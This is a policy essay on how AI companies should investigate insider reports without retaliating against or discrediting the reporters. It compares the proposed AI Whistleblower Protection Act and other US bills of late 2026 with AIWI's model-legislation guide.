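On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. Whatever the court decides, a company that suspects someone of recording its executives has to identify that person without warning the suspects first. At the start it can't know whether the person is a spy, a competitor or an employee gathering proof of wrongdoing.

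Transformer accepts that executives have reason to fear staff giving away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. A competitor that learns how a model works may save months of research, and a court order can't erase that knowledge.

Reports can also be wrong, and a wrong report can damage the reputation of the manager it accuses. Debevoise points out that an employee may raise a valid concern without knowing the costs and risks of the alternatives. In Case A, the manager's reason for waiting might have been sound.

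A justified leak inquiry and a reprisal can both begin with a request for someone's laptop, so a good procedure leaves dated records that let an outsider tell them apart.

### Choosing the investigator

The company should log a report when it arrives and give it to an investigator who doesn't work for anyone accused in it. In Case A that rules out the security team. The board could appoint an outside law firm with its own technical experts. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's July 2026 guide to drafting legislation, recommends that reporting channels be independent of executives and of the company's lawyers, ideally with the board in charge. Transformer criticised OpenAI's channel in December 2025 because it ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

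Debevoise recommends outside lawyers partly because they strengthen a company's claim that its investigation is privileged, but the insider may never see a privileged report. The board should therefore ask for a separate summary of the findings that she can read and show to a regulator.

An independent investigator makes it harder for the people accused to conclude that the only problem is the person who reported them. If investigators confirm 30 per cent of reports about junior staff but none about executives, the board should ask why, because the process may be failing.

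The investigator should keep the reporter's name from her managers to limit rumours. Managers can often guess who she is, so the company should record her access, duties and regular meetings on the day she reports, then check every month for signs that someone is excluding her.

### Examining the report before the reporter

The investigator should secure and read the evidence the report describes before anyone looks into the person who sent it. In Case A, the investigator would read the agent's logs before examining the engineer's laptop. In Case B, the agency would copy the officials' signing times before asking how the analyst got his spreadsheet. If the company thinks the reporter has broken a rule, a different investigator should open a separate file and note what prompted it and when.

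Requiring a company to investigate the report first prevents it from responding by investigating the reporter. Violations are easy to spot because requests for data are dated. For example, a company violated the requirement if it searched the reporter's phone in the first week and let the relevant logs expire in the fifth.

A strict order of steps would be dangerous if an insider were copying model weights. The company should be able to block downloads or collect a device at once, provided that it gives the independent investigator its reason within, say, two working days. The law firm Debevoise advises employers to consider involving lawyers before they cut off the access of someone who has raised a concern, so even a firm that advises employers sees this as risky.

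### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Staff who work with outside evaluators need to know in advance what they may share. A page or two of rules could list the evaluators, the permitted channels, and the subjects that need approval, along with who gives approval and how quickly. The rules should forbid disappearing messages, since a full record protects both sides. An employee who follows written advice shouldn't face discipline if the company later reverses it.

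Clear rules make it harder to damage someone with a vague charge of mishandling information. OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies, while the researchers said that the company was still writing those policies. A dated copy of the policies would have shown who was right. The rules have failed if a company punishes someone under a version written after the conversation in question, or if evaluators find that employees have stopped answering their questions. Clear rules also help the company, which can put details of model design off limits and discipline anyone who shares them anyway.

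More companies will need such rules soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told the developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Outside review before discipline

Before a company fires, demotes or suspends a recent critic, someone outside the company should check its reason. "Recent critic" could mean anyone who has made a report in the past year, or whom managers suspect of preparing one. The reviewer would read the evidence, the rule the employee is accused of breaking as it stood at the time, and the records of how the company treated other people who broke it. The review should usually take no more than a week, during which the company could keep the employee on full pay but away from sensitive systems.

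This makes it harder to use a sudden bad appraisal, or a rule that nobody else has to follow, as a pretext. It can also help an employer that has acted fairly. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm that advises companies, suggests in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) that a thorough process showing that the employer's action was "fair, consistent, and justified" is among the best defences to a whistleblower's claim.

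Managers could avoid the review by calling a dismissal a job cut, which is how UBS explained Trevor Murray's, so the review has to cover redundancies too. A reviewer who never objects is a sign that the review is failing. If one proposed dismissal in ten were unfair and the reviewer caught every unfair one, the chance of 30 approvals in a row would be only 4 per cent. The board should fix the reviewer's fee and term in advance, so that the reviewer can't lose the contract for objecting.

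### What the company may say about her

A company can deny an insider's claim and publish evidence against it without describing her character. It should prohibit any comment on her health, motives or performance, on or off the record. If it needs to accuse her of specific misconduct, the independent investigator should first confirm the evidence, and the company should show her the wording a day before publication. It should also release her from any non-disparagement agreement to the extent needed for her to reply.

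Without safeguards, a company can publicly attack an insider's account while she is barred from speaking. Transformer describes how policy and communications staff at Meta, Facebook's parent, used social media to denounce a book by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. Meta then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book.

This rule limits rumours, hints about mental health and public accusations. It has probably failed if an unnamed "person familiar with the matter" tells a newspaper that the insider was struggling, or if several executives use the same phrase about her. The company can still answer everything she said about its conduct. Employers may object that the public would hear only one side, which would be a good objection to a rule requiring complete silence but not to this one.

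### Closing the case and publishing results

The reporter should get a written answer. Ganz and Koch cite the EU directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. If she was wrong but had good reason to be worried, the letter should say both. Her next manager may read a file marked "unsubstantiated" as a record of a false accusation, whereas a fair letter protects both her and the people she accused.

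The company should then publish yearly figures on how many reports it received, how many it confirmed, how long they took and what happened to the people who made them. This makes it harder to remove critics quietly over several months. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, has campaigned for companies to publish details of their reporting systems, including figures on their use and outcomes. He told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

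Suppose 80 people made reports and 12 of them (15 per cent) left within a year, compared with 8 per cent of all staff. If reporters had the same 8 per cent chance of leaving, 12 or more would leave only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Some of the 12 may have been planning to leave anyway, so the figure doesn't prove retaliation, but it is a reason to examine their cases. If reports fall almost to zero, employees may have stopped trusting the process. A small company should combine several years of figures so that nobody can identify a reporter from them.

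### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House on the same day. Both bills went to committee, and neither appears to have advanced since. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which tracks the Senate bill, still listed that bill in committee with no recorded activity.

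Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed amending the annual defence bill to include nearly identical protections. These could still become law if the final defence bill includes them.

Broader AI bills have given whistleblowers less attention. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released on 4 June, included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post, found "not one word" of those protections in it. The bill includes a confidential way for any member of the public to report an AI incident to the Commerce Department, but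 an employee who used it could lose her job for doing so.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Terms on whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Apparently still in committee | The whole bill |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Included |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | None in the July version |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None in the sponsors' announcement |
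| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | None in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the last three bills doesn't mention whistleblowers, but it is short and could easily have left out a minor section. On 19 November the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, announced an outline that covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and penalties. Even groups that want strict AI laws, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), left whistleblower protections out of their minimum demands when they wrote to Senate leaders in September, though they said the protections "deserve Congress's attention".

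These bills could still make insiders easier to believe. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who can open the agent's logs has much less need to decide whether the engineer in Case A is trustworthy. FRONTIER and MONITOR would instead rely on independent verification organisations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports to a government agency but not to a private evaluator, so an employee who reported to one of these organisations might be unprotected.

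The White House accord of September 2026 gives insiders no enforceable protection, because an employee can't sue over a voluntary promise. Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called it "morally binding". Its most discussed commitments concern auditors and internal safety teams. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Those standards could include a reporting procedure, but it would still be a promise that employees couldn't enforce.

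### How the act compares with AIWI's guide

Ganz and Koch's guide covers seven areas, from the subjects of a report to the duties of the agency that receives it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act follows its main principles but leaves out many of its details.

| Clause | AIWI's guide | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | State and federal law | Federal law, plus lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
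| Lawful dangers | Dangers to public safety, health or national security | Failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger |
| Motive, form or age of the report | Irrelevant | Not mentioned |
| Reports made as part of the job | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Refusing to break the law | Protected | Not mentioned |
| People covered | Staff, contractors, directors, applicants, outside evaluators, helpers, some relatives | Current and former employees and paid contractors |
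| People thought likely to report | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Proof | Contributing-factor test, with retaliation presumed for 90 days | Contributing-factor test |
| Silencing agreements | Companies may not make them | Cannot waive rights under the act |
| Penalties | Fines based on revenue, criminal liability for managers | None |
| Time limit | At least three years | Apparently 90 days for the first complaint |
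| Recipients | Managers, authorities, Congress | Much the same |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Not mentioned |
| Interim relief | Court order on reasonable cause | Labor Department order |
| Pay | Double back pay, with equity included | Double back pay, equity not mentioned |
| Visas | Temporary right to stay | Not mentioned |
| Notice to staff | Required | Not mentioned |
| Agencies | Technical experts, deadlines, published figures | Not mentioned |

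The time limit could defeat many claims. The act adopts the complaint procedure of an airline safety law, which gives employees 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The same deadline defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims. An employee may have up to six years to sue in court, but only if she has filed with the Labor Department first.

Leaving equity out of back pay could halve what an employee recovers. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who spent a year out of work would get about $1.1 million in double back pay if a court counted the equity, and about $557,000 if it didn't. Sayidali and colleagues add that staff at private companies often can't sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale. The company can therefore pressure an employee without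 firing her, so Sayidali and colleagues suggest a one-sentence provision treating taking back equity as retaliation.

The guide's ban on silencing agreements would help people who haven't yet decided to report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO finding that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC can already punish a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one of its cases in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act includes no penalty for imposing one, so a company could still use an unlawful clause to deter employees who believe it is binding.

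Fines based on revenue make sense for companies of this size. The $10,000 penalty in California's general whistleblower law is about what a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in every minute.

The guide is less convincing on public disclosure. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting it because doing so would be "unprecedented in the US", but the Whistleblower Protection Act already protects most civil servants who take an unclassified warning to a newspaper. The law the guide proposes would protect people who work for outside evaluators, but it would not clearly protect an AI company's employee who talks to them. So OpenAI's dismissed researchers might still have had no claim under such a law.

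### Whether the act would stop preemptive discrediting

The act's main strength is that it covers dangers that break no law, which LawAI calls the "first, and most important" point in its favour. If the engineer in Case A believed that a lawful release could kill 20 people, the act could protect her, while SB 53 would not. But the act protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, and a company could argue that an engineer who reports a danger within an hour of finding it hasn't yet seen anyone fail to respond. Legislators could prevent that argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

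The act protects employees less before they report. It forbids retaliation for a lawful act "done by" the employee in providing information, so a company could fire her the day before she writes to a regulator and argue that she had not yet done anything the act protects. Most insiders tell a supervisor first, which already counts as a report, but the gap would hurt those who don't because they expect their managers to discredit them. California's "may disclose" wording would close it.

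The text doesn't mention retaliatory investigations. It does ban harassment and discrimination in working conditions, which might cover months of interviews and searches. But a court could follow *Sistek* and hold that an inquiry alone isn't enough. The guide's long list of reprisals includes punitive transfers and lost training, but it also omits investigations.

Interim relief matters for credibility because an engineer who still has her job is harder to discredit as a bitter former employee. It can also come before her shares are due to vest. Under the procedure the act adopts, the Labor Department can order a company to reinstate an employee once it finds reasonable cause, and the company's objections don't suspend the order. Few people would benefit, since the department has upheld so few similar claims. Enforcement is also uncertain, because a federal appeals court refused to enforce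 one of these orders in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006). Ganz and Koch would let employees ask a judge directly for interim relief, as SB 53 does.

A company could reasonably object to restoring an employee's access if it suspects her of theft. A judge could instead order the company to keep paying her and let her shares vest while she stays at home. The Labor Department calls this "economic reinstatement" and has said it may order this remedy in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

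Neither the act nor the guide includes steps for repairing a reputation. The act bans blacklisting and discrimination after employment ends, which would help against a damaging reference, and lets a court order "any other appropriate remedy". Legislators could specify that such remedies include correcting the whistleblower's personnel file and writing to everyone who received a false accusation. A broad ban on criticising whistleblowers would probably violate the First Amendment, which also protects companies' speech. The act wouldn't cover outsiders such as Jacob Coxon's critics.

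### Objections from employers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines AI broadly, with only a small exception for common products such as word processors. Fisher Phillips warns that the act would apply to nearly any AI system and invite complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards or "other subjective concerns". But the employee's belief must be reasonable and the danger must be substantial and specific, a test that federal whistleblower law has used for decades. Limiting the act to AI developers would exclude staff at a hospital or an insurer who see a model making decisions that a doctor only signs. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress has passed similar laws for other dangerous industries, including nuclear power in 1978.

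The act threatens trade secrets less than employers may fear, because it protects only reports made within the company or to the government. It also covers only a "lawful act", so a company could still punish someone who stole a colleague's password. But neither the act nor the guide specifies which documents an insider may copy. A clear rule would help employers as much as insiders, since both now have to wait for a judge to decide.

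Employers have a better case against some of the guide's additions. The 90-day presumption would give employees who expect to be fired more reason to complain first. A company with dated evidence of an employee's poor work could rebut the presumption, but it would have to pay lawyers to do so, and the guide would let only employees recover their legal fees. New York's rule seems fairer, because it lets a court make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact. Criminal liability could also make managers afraid to discipline a whistleblower who really is selling secrets, so legislators should limit it to deliberate reprisals.

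Employers with the most valuable secrets worry most about a ban on retaliatory investigations, and Congress has already held back from imposing one on federal agencies. A narrower rule could require a company, before it searches anyone's devices, to write down a reason that doesn't depend on that person's report or opinions. A company could easily meet that test with evidence of a hidden recorder in a conference room, but not with a manager's remark that an engineer had become "difficult" since she wrote to the head of security.
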